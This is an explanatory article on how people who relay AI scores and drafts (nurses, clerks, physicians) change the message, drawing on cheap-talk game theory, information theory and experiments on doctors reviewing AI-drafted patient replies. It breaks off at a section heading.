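# People who pass on AI recommendations: how the message changes between the system and the person who acts on it

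## What it means to relay an AI recommendation

AI systems often give a score, a forecast or advice to one person while another person acts on it. For example, a nurse phones a doctor about a risk score, an analyst reads a demand forecast and briefs a manager who has never used the forecasting software, or a doctor tells a patient what a survival model predicts. The person relaying the output can repeat it word for word, shorten it, soften it, disagree with it or withhold it, and the person who acts on it decides based on what they are told.

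On one surgical ward, hospital software reads the records every hour and estimates how likely each patient is to deteriorate within a day. It produces 62% for one man, and a nurse sees the figure and phones the doctor on call. The software is the *source system*, which can be any algorithm or AI model that produces a score, prediction, recommendation or draft. The nurse is the *intermediary*, who receives the output and conveys it in some form to someone else. The doctor, who acts on her message and has not seen the screen, is the *recipient*. A recipient can also be someone the message only affects, as the patient would be if the nurse told him his score. The *raw output* is the 62% before anyone has selected from it or reworded it. If the doctor can open the same screen himself, he has a *direct channel*.

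### Relaying and deciding

Most research on people and algorithms leaves out the person who relays the recommendation. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which an algorithm gives a recommendation to a "judge", meaning anyone who makes the final decision, and the algorithm's designer tries to bring that decision close to the ideal one. Most experiments follow the same plan. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), a study of pension portfolios, every participant received AI advice directly, and the researchers varied its content. Final portfolios moved by a substantial part of the difference between recommendations, but not all of it.

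Some of the advice is lost even when the person making the decision reads it directly from the screen. Relaying it through someone else adds a second point where it can be lost. If the nurse's wording conveys half the difference between a high score and a low one, and the doctor acts on half of what he hears, only a quarter of the difference affects the patient's treatment. A study that recorded only the score and the treatment would detect that quarter but could not show whether the nurse or the doctor had lost the rest.

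A recipient with a direct channel to the AI still has to use it to get the advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) separates access from use in a forecasting game. In one part, advice appears automatically, and in another, participants must enter a code within a time limit to get advice from a personal AI. A doctor who could log in to the ward system at two in the morning is like the participants who must enter a code.

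There is less research on the intermediaries themselves. In *Risky business*, Walsh, McKillop and colleagues (2021) searched the medical literature for studies of how clinicians and health organisations communicate predictive model results to patients. They read 73 articles in full and kept ten, only one of which measured clinical outcomes, at six and twelve months. The search dates from November 2019, so the number of studies will have grown. Even then, patients received such estimates mainly through providers. *Constructing Algorithmic Authority* (2025), a study of the agencies between Chinese live-streaming platforms and their performers, finds a similar gap in research on management by algorithm, which has concentrated on the direct relation between platform and worker.

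### What the nurse can change

In *selective relay*, a nurse passes on some of the system's outputs and not others, or only part of an output. She might not call the doctor at all, because six other patients have scores above 50% and this one is asleep. Or she might call and give the score without mentioning that it jumped from 20% in an hour. Delay also counts, since waiting until six to call leaves the doctor without the score for four hours. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that nurses at Duke University's hospital learned to avoid passing on sepsis alerts at certain times of day.

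The nurse can also put the output in other words, which is called *reframing*. "He's high risk" could describe a risk of 62% or 95%, and a doctor deciding which of two patients to see first needs the number. "A bit raised" is even less useful. Reframing can also change the certainty and the reasons given. For example, the nurse may say that she is worried about the man's breathing and mention the software only if the doctor asks.

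*Substitution* goes further, replacing the system's estimate with the intermediary's own. The nurse has looked at the patient, thinks 62% is absurd, and tells the doctor that the system puts him at about 30%. The doctor believes this is the system's estimate. If she had said "the system gives 62%, and I think it's wrong", she would have departed from the output just as much, but openly. Both are cases of *override*, an intermediary's departure from the system's recommendation, whether or not anyone records it. One motive for a hidden override is to protect one's professional standing. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) models workers whose reputations suffer when they follow an algorithm, such as a treasury employee who projects a firm's cash flows.

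Finally, she can alter the inputs. She replaces the earlier breathing rate of 24 with 16, the software recalculates, and she accurately reports the new figure of 41%. Loan officers can do the same with an applicant's details. Giving the doctor direct access to the software would expose an omission, a rewording or a substitution, but not a changed input, because the doctor would see 41% too. Whether she has done anything wrong depends on whether 16 is the man's actual breathing rate.

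People altered messages as they passed them on long before AI. *A Study of Organizational Information Search, Acquisition, Storage and Retrieval* (Huber, 1986), a report for the US Army, reviews decades of research on messages inside organisations in a chapter written with Richard Daft. People route, summarise, delay and modify messages, and the modifications range from well-meant corrections of small errors to replacing one message with another. Officials exaggerate what reflects well on them and play down what doesn't. People hold back bad news that might bring them harm, and one experiment from 1970 found that they softened it to spare the listener even when no harm could follow. They also shift a message towards what they already believed, and lose more of it when they are overloaded.

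The same review tells a story about an order that several people relayed in turn. In 1967 the headquarters of a US Army division in Vietnam forbade burning hamlets on any occasion. The brigade told the battalion not to burn any unless it was absolutely convinced that the Viet Cong were in them. The battalion told the company to burn the hamlet if it thought any Viet Cong were there, and the company commander ordered his troops to burn it down. The brigade had only added an exception, but the battalion turned that exception into an instruction and required only belief rather than absolute conviction. This is relevant to any *oversight chain*, a series of people who must pass on information about an AI system for it to reach those who can stop or correct the system.

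This is only one anecdote, though, and striking anecdotes get retold. Huber and Daft note that there is very little research on faithful summarising, perhaps because accurate relays make dull findings. The older literature therefore probably overstates how often relays go wrong. It also concerns messages that people composed, and a percentage from a machine may be easier to pass on accurately by phone than an opinion.

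Suppose the man on the ward dies. The doctor heard only "a bit raised". The nurse did phone the doctor and had no authority to order treatment. The manufacturer points out that its software produced 62% and that a clinician was supposed to judge it. All three accounts can be true. *Accountability diffusion* is this spreading of responsibility over system, intermediary and recipient until no one has to answer for the result. It comes from the arrangement itself, so it would have happened even if the nurse had read out the exact figure. Changes in relay make it harder to undo, because the hospital's log may include the score and the doctor's order but not what the nurse told the doctor.

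### Conclusions without their evidence

When the nurse says "high risk, please come", she passes on only the conclusion she has drawn from the score, the chart and the look of the patient. March and Simon (1993), in *Organizations* (first published in 1958), call this *uncertainty absorption*, which happens when someone infers something from a body of evidence and communicates the inference instead of the evidence. The next person doesn't hear about any doubt behind the inference, so it looks like a fact.

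With an AI system this happens at least twice. The 62% is already an inference, and it comes without the readings behind it or any indication of how often the software is wrong about patients like this one. Then the nurse turns the number into "high risk", which leaves the doctor with even less information. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the general problem that decision-makers must guess how strong the experts' evidence is if they aren't told.

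Relaying a recommendation also shifts power to the person who relays it. The sociologist Perrow (1973), in *The short and glorious history of organizational theory*, took from March and Simon the idea that people can steer a decision without giving orders, by controlling its premises. He was thinking of managers and their subordinates, and the devices he listed included organisational vocabularies, which highlight some kinds of information and screen out others. On the ward, the influence runs upwards. The nurse cannot order a transfer to intensive care, but if the hospital's only words for a score are "high" and "low", her choice between them may decide whether the patient is transferred.

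Still, somebody has to absorb some uncertainty, because a doctor covering forty patients cannot read forty charts and needs summaries. When a nurse phones him with one, he can also ask for some of the evidence it left out. Huber and Daft rank media by their capacity to change someone's understanding. Face-to-face conversation comes first, then the telephone, then letters and memos, and last formal documents, which include computer reports. By that ranking, the nurse's call improves on the system's raw output in at least this respect.

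### When a change is a distortion

She may also improve on its content. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) assumes that each side has information the other lacks. The machine has patterns from large amounts of data, and the person may see features of the case that are visible only on the spot. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) also gives the decision-maker information that the algorithm doesn't have. In both models, the person with this private information makes the decision. On the ward, the nurse has the information but the doctor decides. If the blood-pressure cuff had slipped and the software was working from a false reading, the doctor learns of it only if she tells him in the same call as the score. If she reports only the 62%, she repeats the software's output accurately but misleads him.

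A relayed recommendation should be judged by how well it informs the recipient, not by its fidelity to the raw output. *Distortion* here means a change in relay that leaves the recipient worse informed than the raw output would have, and we can test for it by looking at the recipient's decisions. (Huber and Daft use the word more broadly, to include even well-meant corrections.) *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) evaluates an AI adviser by the expected loss of the final decisions, after the human has accepted or rejected the advice. The same measure works for a relay if we compare three conditions. Let L(message), L(raw) and L(both) be the recipient's expected loss with only what the intermediary conveys, with only the raw output, and with both together.

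- If L(message) is greater than L(raw), the relay distorts. If it is smaller, the relay improves the output.
- If L(both) is smaller than L(message), the intermediary left out something the recipient could have used.
- If L(both) is smaller than L(raw), the intermediary contributed something the system lacked.

An invented example shows why the third condition matters. A system gives 100 patients a score of 62%, and 62 of them deteriorate. For 20 of the patients, the score rests on a reading from a slipped cuff, and only 2 of those 20 deteriorate. Of the other 80, 60 deteriorate. A missed case counts as a loss of 3 and a needless treatment as a loss of 1, so treating makes sense whenever the risk exceeds 25%. The nurse tells the doctor about every slipped cuff. For 20 patients with sound readings, however, she leaves out the score and says only that they look well. Of these 20, 15 deteriorate,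 the same rate as in the other 60 patients with sound readings. The doctor, hearing no score for them, stays away.

| What the doctor has | Treated | Needlessly treated | Missed | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's message | 60 | 15 | 17 | 66 |
| Raw output | 100 | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| Both | 80 | 20 | 2 | 26 |

On balance, the nurse distorts the message, so a hospital that compared only her message with the raw output would remove her from the process. This would improve on the existing arrangement, but the hospital would lose what she knows about the cuffs. Using that knowledge would reduce the loss by another 12 points.

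The test has to count silence as a message. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations* treats "no recommendation" as one of the messages an algorithm can send, which makes an unassisted decision a special case of an assisted one. The same applies to a nurse who doesn't ring, and a study of only the calls she made would miss every patient she kept quiet about. If someone has altered the inputs, the right comparison is with the output from the original inputs, which is 62%, not 41%.

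Giving a doctor both the system's score and the nurse's message may not work best. More information never hurts an ideal reasoner, but a tired doctor may count the same low blood pressure twice, once in the score and once in the nurse's worry about it. Showing him the raw output can also change what he wants. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models a decision-maker who feels an extra loss when he goes against the machine and turns out to be wrong. A doctor who fears that loss might treat a patient he would otherwise have rightly left alone.

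Applying the test also requires data on outcomes and some agreement about how bad each error is. Researchers often have neither, so they measure how close the recipient's beliefs end up to the system's output instead. That is easier, but the nurse would score worse for mentioning the cuff.

No single kind of evidence is likely to supply all of this. Formal models can show which messages follow from an intermediary's incentives, given assumptions that may not hold on a real hospital ward. Laboratory experiments can run the three conditions on identical cases, but usually with participants who have little at stake. Randomised trials can show whether changing who sees the output alters real decisions, but seldom what people said to each other in between. Records of lending, forecasting and casework can show how often, and in which direction, people depart from a system's output, if someone logged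 both versions. Fieldwork is the best source for the reasons behind a particular decision, but it covers only one or two workplaces. Surveys and interviews reach many more people and can show what they believe they pass on, or are willing to admit to. Inquiries and court cases can reconstruct a single relay in great detail, but nearly always one that ended badly. The law can show who had a duty to pass something on, check it or explain it, but not whether they did.

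## What formal models predict about messages passed through a person

Suppose a clerk receives a risk score, has never met the person it describes, and forwards it to a manager. Nothing the clerk writes can tell the manager more about the case than the score did. This is the *data processing inequality*, a basic theorem of information theory. Call the fact that matters X (whether a patient will deteriorate, say), the system's output Y and the clerk's message Z. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

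I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I(X; Y) is the *mutual information* of X and Y, the average amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X.

The proof is short. We can add up the information that the score and the message jointly carry about X in either order:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

The second term on the left is what the message adds for someone who already has the score, which is zero for the clerk's message. The last term on the right is what the score would add for someone who has heard only the message, and it can't be negative. So I(X; Z) can't exceed I(X; Y), and the two are equal only if the message keeps everything in the score that is relevant to the case, as "62 in 100" does for 62%.

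The same limit applies to decisions. If the recipient makes the best possible use of what he hears, his expected loss from acting on the message, L(message), is never smaller than his expected loss from acting on the original, L(raw), however we weigh the errors. Economists call such a message a garbling of the original. In *Mediated Persuasion*, Kosenko (2020) studies a mediator who can garble the signals a sender has designed.

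Real recipients don't always make the best use of what they hear. *Decision-aid or Controller?* describes a loan manager who underweights high probabilities, so he treats a true 80% chance of repayment as if it were 67%. If he is told 94%, he makes the decision he should have made at 80%. A clerk who knew about this habit could improve the manager's decisions without knowing anything about the applicants. This works only while the manager doesn't notice the adjustment.

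The theorem stops applying once the nurse looks at the patient, because her message Z then depends on both the score Y and what she sees, U. I(X; Z | Y) can now be positive, and the limit becomes I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y, U). If she knows that the blood-pressure cuff has slipped, her message can carry more information about X than the score does. It can also carry much less, because the new limit is only an upper bound.

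### What silence comes to mean

A system screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will deteriorate. It flags 170, catching 80 of the 100 and raising 90 false alarms. An overloaded nurse passes on a random 60% of the flags. A second nurse passes on just as many but chooses them using what she sees at the bedside, and only 8 of the 68 flags she holds back are for patients who will deteriorate. As before, a missed case counts as a loss of 3 and a needless treatment as a loss of 1, and the doctor treats the patients he hears about.

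| | Every flag passed on | 60% passed on at random | 60% passed on by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events among flags the doctor hears | 80 of 170 (47%) | 48 of 102 (47%) | 72 of 102 (71%) |
| Events among all other patients | 20 of 830 (2.4%) | 52 of 898 (5.8%) | 28 of 898 (3.1%) |
| Total loss | 150 | 210 | 114 |

The doctor can't detect the random losses from the calls he gets, because 47% of those calls are real whether or not others are lost. The harm is among the patients he hears nothing about, whose event rate has more than doubled. If the ward sends patients home early when their risk is below 5%, it will now send home a group that should have stayed.

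The doctor makes better decisions with the second nurse's selection than with the full list of flags. Holding back 68 flags reduces the total loss only if fewer than 17 of them (25%) are real, and 25% is also the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. A hospital could tell the two nurses apart by comparing the hit rate among the flags each passes on with the system's usual 47%, provided that treatment doesn't hide which patients would have deteriorated.

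### Why an exact number isn't believable

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows more than the receiver and wants a somewhat different decision. Economists call this *cheap talk* because messages cost nothing to send and the receiver can't check them.

On the ward, let the score θ be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The doctor chooses a level of treatment a and loses (a − θ)². The nurse loses (a − θ − b)², with a bias b of 0.05, so she always wants treatment 0.05 higher than the doctor does. Both know all this.

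Suppose the person relaying an AI's score to a doctor wants him to act as if it were 0.05 higher. If he takes her numbers at face value, she can get what she wants for a patient at 0.62 by saying 0.67. If he learns to subtract 0.05 from whatever she says, she can say 0.72 instead. He can undo any fixed amount of padding, but as long as every score has its own message, she can always send one that means a slightly higher score to him. Whatever code they settle on, she would rather describe a patient at 0.62 with the message that means 0.67.

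Wolitzky's (2024) MIT course slides, *Lecture 4*, give a version with four possible scores (0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4) and a bias of 3/16. If the true score is 0, reporting it honestly leaves the sender 3/16 away from the decision she wants, while claiming 1/4 leaves her only 1/16 away. With a bias below 1/8, she would tell the truth because claiming the next score up would overshoot by too much.

Coarse categories have the same effect when scores are continuous. Suppose the nurse uses only a few words, each covering an interval of scores, and the doctor responds to each word with the midpoint of its interval. At the cut between two intervals, she must be indifferent between the two words. Her preferred treatment at a cut t₁ is t₁ + b, so this has to lie halfway between the two midpoints:

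t₁ + b = ½ [ (t₀ + t₁)/2 + (t₁ + t₂)/2 ]

Rearranging gives t₂ − t₁ = (t₁ − t₀) + 4b, so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.05, the difference is 0.2. Three intervals of length ℓ, ℓ + 0.2 and ℓ + 0.4 must add up to 1, so ℓ = 0.133 and the cuts fall at 0.133 and 0.467. Four intervals would need 4ℓ + 1.2 = 1, which makes ℓ negative, so this bias allows at most three messages.

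The doctor responds to "low", "medium" and "high" with treatment levels of 0.067, 0.300 and 0.733. "High" covers more than half the scale, so patients at 62% and 95% get the same word and the same treatment. The nurse is most precise about the healthiest patients because "low" works against what she wants, so the doctor can believe it.

*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the general rule that an equilibrium with j messages exists only if the bias b is below 1/(2j(j − 1)), which is 1/12 for three messages and 1/24 for four. Above a bias of 1/4, nothing the sender says is informative. At a bias of 0.05, the paper's formula gives the doctor an expected loss of 0.0159, compared with 0.0833 if he hears nothing and zero if he can see the score. The nurse's expected loss is 0.0184 in the three-message equilibrium but would be 0.0025 if she could commit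 to reading out the number, so most of her loss comes from the doctor being unable to take her at her word rather than from the extra treatment she wants.

Even three messages are not guaranteed, because there is always an equilibrium in which the doctor ignores her and she has no reason to choose her words carefully. Theorists usually assume that people end up in the most informative equilibrium because both sides prefer it.

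One remedy is to show the nurse less detail. If the software displayed only ten equal bands, moving a patient up one band would raise the treatment by 0.1. A nurse who wants 0.05 more would gain nothing by doing so, so she could report all ten bands honestly. The doctor's expected loss would fall from 0.0159 to about 0.0008. Jain and Roy credit Fischer and Stocken (2001) with showing that communication can be best when the sender is imperfectly informed. On a ward, this would work only if the nurse couldn't tell where the patient fell within a band by looking at him.

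Information that both sides share also affects how much detail gets through. Jain and Roy model a regional manager who knows the local conditions and a head office that sets capacity. The manager wants more expansion than head office does, especially when demand looks strong, so a forecast of strong demand makes her reports on local conditions less credible. In their main example, a fully revealing forecast lets her make five distinctions after weak news and none after strong news. The best forecast is vaguer and lets her make four distinctions after one piece of news and two after the other. Head office can still use the full forecast for its own decision and give the manager only the vaguer version. But a design like this one, which skips some levels of detail, is best in only about one case in 25 and reduces head office's loss by at most about 10%.

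### A second person in between

A bed manager may also relay messages between the nurse and the doctor. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) studies chains of people who all want to influence the final decision. If each person always responds to a given message in the same way, adding intermediaries cannot improve communication, a more biased intermediary can reduce but not increase the information that gets through, and the order of the intermediaries makes no difference.

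An intermediary's bias doesn't always do harm, because a small bias may not be enough to make him change a coarse message. If a nurse with a bias of 0.1 says "low" below 0.3 and "high" above it, the doctor responds with 0.15 or 0.65. A bed manager relaying the message would change "low" to "high" only if his preferred treatment were closer to 0.65 than to 0.15, which requires an upward bias of more than 0.25.

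Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2011), in *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk*, use this case to show how a second channel can help. One intermediary with a bias of 0.8 would ruin the message, but two of them can both pass it on honestly if each hears from the nurse separately. They stay honest because the doctor would take any disagreement between them as proof that the score is zero, a conclusion both would hate. This arrangement seems too fragile to rely on. Wolitzky makes the same complaint about similar equilibria with two senders, which can break down if the senders occasionally observe the wrong thing.

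The results change when an intermediary randomises. The formulas in the appendix let us work through a case in which the nurse's bias is 0.3, too large for her to tell the doctor anything useful directly. Even with a score of zero she would rather claim a high one. The bed manager wants treatment set 0.1 lower than the doctor does. In equilibrium:

- The nurse reports "low" when the score is below 0.2 and "high" otherwise.
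- The bed manager passes on every "low", but changes three in eight of the "high" reports to "low".
- The doctor responds to "low" with 0.4 and to "high" with 0.6.

The downgraded cases raise the average score of patients reported as "low", so the doctor treats those patients more than he otherwise would. This gives the nurse less reason to exaggerate. At a score of exactly 0.2 she has none, because she wants treatment of 0.5, halfway between the 0.4 the doctor gives after "low" and the 0.6 he gives after "high". The doctor's expected loss falls from 0.0833 to 0.0733, even though the bed manager misreports nearly 40% of the "high" cases.

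In *Communication via a strategic mediator*, Ivanov (2010) proves that for any bias there is a self-interested mediator who serves the recipient as well as the best neutral one, meaning a person or device committed in advance to a rule for adding noise. With a uniform score, the best such rule leaves the doctor with a loss of b(1 − b)/3, where b is the bias of the person at the source. That loss is 0.070 here, and a bed manager with a downward bias of 0.133 would match it. Mediation helps mostly when the person at the source is badly biased. For the original nurse, whose bias is 0.05, it reduces the loss only from 0.0159 to 0.0158.

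An intermediary usually has to be biased in the opposite direction from the expert to improve on direct communication. In Ivanov's model, an intermediary who is unbiased, or who leans the same way as the expert but less strongly, can't do so. Mechtenberg and Münster (2012), in *A strategic mediator who is biased in the same direction*, found an exception. Their model has four possible states, from 0 to 3, and an intermediary who may be honest or may push every message upwards, and nobody else knows which. An expert whose patient is at 0 then hesitates to say 1, because the intermediary might raise it again and the treatment would be far too high. With an expert bias of 0.55 and an 80% chance that the intermediary is honest, their formula puts the decision-maker's expected loss at about 0.27, compared with 0.50 without an intermediary. If the expert's bias exceeds 1, the intermediary doesn't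 help.

A telephone call can achieve some of this without a mediator. Wolitzky gives an example from Krishna and Morgan that we can apply to a nurse with a bias of 0.1. She first says whether the score is above 0.2. If it is, there is a 5/9 chance that the doctor has time for another question, in which case the nurse says whether it is above 0.4. The risk of being cut off after saying "above 0.2" deters her from exaggerating at the start. The chance of a second question lowers the doctor's loss by only about 3%, from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

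Some laboratory evidence supports the basic mechanism. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) describes an experiment by Blume, Lai and Lim in which mediation led senders to reveal more and raised the receiver's payoff. It also notes earlier work in which the harm from noise could outweigh the benefit of more honesty.

These results apply less to AI recommendations than they seem to. Each compares a message passed through a mediator with a direct report from a biased person. In the bed manager example, the doctor's loss would be zero if he could see the score himself. The gains also come entirely from making the first speaker more candid, and a model with fixed weights doesn't change its scores according to who will relay them. The results could apply where something at the source responds to incentives, such as a person entering the data, a vendor choosing the alarm threshold or a model trained on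 how people react to its advice.

### When departing from the machine is costly

In the models above, a recommendation matters only for what it reveals. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, the extra loss from wrongly overruling the machine is a personal cost Δ. Write c₁ for the loss from a needless treatment and c₂ for the loss from a missed case. Without the extra cost, the doctor leaves a patient alone when the risk is at most c₁/(c₁ + c₂), or 25% with losses of 1 and 3. After a recommendation to treat, the cut-off becomes

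c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

If missing a case after overruling the machine adds 4 to his loss, he leaves alone only patients with a risk of 12.5% or less.

The paper proves that the fear of overruling the machine never improves decisions, and that in some settings any recommendation is worse than none. But the harm can be small. In the paper's main example, the human and the machine each have half of the relevant information. With losses of 1 and 3, the machine's recommendation reduces the expected loss from 0.375 to 0.188, and even an unlimited fear of overruling it raises the loss only to 0.219.

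The paper suggests that the algorithm should give the intimidating recommendation less often, or give none when its prediction is uncertain. On the ward, the nurse has some control over how much pressure the doctor feels. "The system says treat" exposes the doctor to blame in a way that "I'm worried about him" may not. If she doesn't mention the system, she withholds information but also removes the pressure. The nurse can fear blame too. If she would be blamed for holding back a flag that turned out to be real, she will pass on all 170, including those she knows are false, and the doctor loses the benefit of her judgment.

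*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* gives some evidence that recommendations work better when they leave room for human judgment. Its participants each made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. They did best with an algorithm built on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure, and their decisions were better than those made by unassisted people or by the best algorithm alone.

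### When the recipient also asks an AI

A doctor may check a nurse's message with a chatbot. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* models an adviser who wants the final decision to match a target and can predict what the recipient's personal AI will say, but not whether the recipient will consult it. The recipient averages his own first guess, the adviser's number and, if he consults it, the AI's number.

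Suppose the nurse wants the doctor to settle on 62, his own guess is also 62, and the chatbot would say 42. He averages all the numbers he has, with equal weight. If she knew he would ask the chatbot, she would say 82 to bring the average to 62. If she knew he wouldn't, she would say 62. If there is a 50% chance that he will ask it, her best message is about 68, and he ends up at 65 without the chatbot or 57 with it. Her loss disappears when he is certain to ask the chatbot or certain not to. It is greatest in between, at a 60% chance with these weights.

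The 69 participants in the paper's experiment took part as a university course assignment. When they saw two AI recommendations, their final forecasts put a weight of 0.35 on their own first guess, 0.37 on the AI presented as their organisation's and 0.28 on the one presented as personal. When they had to type a four-character code to see the personal AI's advice, they did so in 51% of rounds. With those weights, the model puts the adviser's worst case at about 58%, close to the observed rate. But people were fairly consistent. Over the two four-character rounds, 28 participants never got the advice and 29 got it both times, so an adviser who knows a particular recipient's habits faces less uncertainty than one who knows only the average.

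The researchers also tested a simple counteracting policy, which set the organisation's advice as far from the truth as the personal AI's, but in the opposite direction. The average error was 24.9, against 30.3 with unadjusted advice, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from 15.4 lower to 4.5 higher. To use this policy, a nurse would need to know the true answer in advance, which she doesn't, and she would also have to guess what the chatbot will say.

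The model assumes that the recipient never realises the adviser is padding the number, which is a much bigger assumption than the averaging. Once the doctor suspects that 68 means 62, he'll start to discount what she says, and the two of them will face Crawford and Sobel's problem again.

### How well the assumptions fit

A nurse can seldom lie as freely as cheap-talk models assume, because hospital software usually stores its scores and someone can check them later. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but can't falsify it. In those models, silence tends to reveal what the sender is withholding. If the doctor knows that the nurse has a score and that she wants the patient to get more treatment, he'll take her silence to mean that the score is low, so she has a reason to report any score that isn't low.

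That reasoning fails when the nurse is in a hurry. She may be silent because she hasn't looked at the screen or because she has three other patients to see first, and the doctor can't tell which. For a rushed ward, the 1,000-patient example is probably a better guide than any of the strategic models. But its assumption that flags are omitted at random may be too optimistic. Wards are busiest when many patients are sick, so the missing flags could be real more often than average.

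A clerk who handles only paperwork fits the data processing inequality well, since he has no private knowledge of the case. But he may have his own interests, as a loan officer paid by the number of loans does. In the strategic models, the recipient must then know the direction and size of the bias. A manager who has worked with one analyst for years may have a fair idea of both. A doctor taking calls from a dozen nurses probably doesn't, and each nurse's bias may change, from wanting more treatment for a patient at noon to wanting fewer phone calls at three in the morning.

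The bed manager does not have to change exactly three reports in eight at random, which no real person would do. Ambrus and colleagues point out that if the others are slightly unsure how strongly he wants to save beds, he can follow a definite rule that looks random to them, and the results stay almost the same. The model still requires the nurse and the doctor to have worked out how often he downgrades reports, which would take long experience or good records.

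The most important assumption may be that the doctor can choose any level of treatment. Often he can only choose whether to transfer the patient. Suppose the doctor would transfer anyone with a risk above 25%, while the nurse thinks a missed case is four times as bad as a needless transfer instead of three, which puts her cut-off at 20%. She says "transfer him" whenever the risk score is above 20%. The doctor knows this and still follows her advice, because the average risk among those patients is 60% if scores are spread evenly. Patients are therefore transferred according to her cut-off instead of his, but the expected loss is only about 1% higher than if he had seen every score himself.

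## Laboratory and simulation experiments on passing messages on

In experiments, people often change a message, or fail to change it, because they overlook an error, forget a detail or misunderstand what a number means. The formal models assume instead that intermediaries understand the output and choose their words to get the decision they want.

A complete experiment on relaying would involve an AI system, an intermediary who is free to alter its output, and a recipient who makes a decision about the case. The closest experiments each lack at least one of these. For instance, doctors have edited AI drafts for fictional patients, and people in retelling experiments have passed on newspaper articles instead of an AI system's output.

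### AI-drafted replies to patients

Many health systems let patients message their doctors online, and a language model can draft the reply. The doctor, as the intermediary, sends the draft as it is, edits it or writes a new reply. The patient normally sees only the final version.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) with 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each reviewed 18 AI drafts, four of which contained significant errors. The errors were a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a reply that ignored signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. For each error, at least 13 physicians missed it, and only one physician corrected all four. Seven to nine physicians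 sent each faulty draft unedited.

These figures also imply that at least four physicians edited each faulty draft but left the error in. A hospital that counted every edited reply as carefully checked would include those replies.

According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 90% of the physicians found the drafts trustworthy and 75% thought them safe to use, although on average each physician had missed about two thirds of the faulty ones. Their trust had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts were sound. Biro and colleagues suspect that the good drafts made the physicians less watchful. If so, a better model would produce fewer errors, but doctors would catch a smaller share of them.

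The experiment was small. Because every participant worked from AI drafts, it doesn't show how many of these mistakes the same physicians would have made writing from scratch. Few would have invented a misspelt drug name, but some might still have mistaken the child's symptoms for a stomach bug.

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that AI drafts need heavy editing. They collected 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinicians at a rural hospital system, used nearly all of them to train models, and tested drafts on another 700 messages. They estimate that the best models would reduce a clinician's editing by only 25% to 26%. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* adds that editing a draft may take physicians longer than writing the reply themselves.

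Clinicians in the Dartmouth study wrote their own replies rather than editing AI drafts, and a program then estimated how much of each draft they would have had to change to arrive at the same text. The study measures how far a draft is from what a clinician writes alone, whereas Biro and colleagues measured what physicians do when given a draft. Both results can hold for the same doctor. In one of Dartmouth's examples, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require some adjustment in diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A doctor who read the diet advice first might have found nothing wrong with it and sent it without thinking to ask about pregnancy.

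Missing questions were typical of the drafts. Seegmiller and colleagues estimated how often different kinds of content appeared in clinicians' replies and in drafts from three small models that had no special instructions:

| Content | Clinicians' replies | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
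| Treatment planning | 19% | 82% |

Telling the models which kinds of content clinicians use raised the share of drafts with questions about symptoms to 26%. Without being told this, the models gave an assessment where a clinician would often have asked for more information first. This fault is hard to spot because the doctor has to notice that a question is missing. The blood clot and the ketoacidosis in the other experiment were omissions too.

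However, a draft can differ greatly from a clinician's reply without being wrong. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, that draft reduced the estimated editing by 24%, about as much as the best models did. Much of the editing they predict would therefore replace one acceptable reply with another.

The 26% saving is also measured against an odd alternative, which is deleting the whole draft sentence by sentence and then writing a new reply. The figure is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model. Its drafts covered 43% of the clinicians' replies, but only 20% of the drafts' content matched those replies. If a clinician wants to send ten sentences, the draft supplies about four of them but is about 22 sentences long, so the clinician deletes 17 and adds six. That makes 23 changes, compared with 32 for deleting the whole draft and writing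 ten new sentences. A clinician who starts with a blank page only has to write the ten. On these averages, the draft saves effort only if deleting a sentence takes less than a quarter of the effort of writing one, and that ignores the time spent reading the draft. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that a draft wouldn't help doctors much unless they had to edit less than 30% of it.

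Doctors in live pilots seem to have reached a similar conclusion. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that clinicians in the pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited those they did use. In an example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, the draft was 103 words long and the physician's reply was 59. These doctors could ignore a draft, while Biro and colleagues asked theirs to review every one, which may explain part of the difference. The high editing rates don't show that the doctors would have caught a dangerous error, because a doctor can shorten a message without checking it.

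### Retelling along a chain

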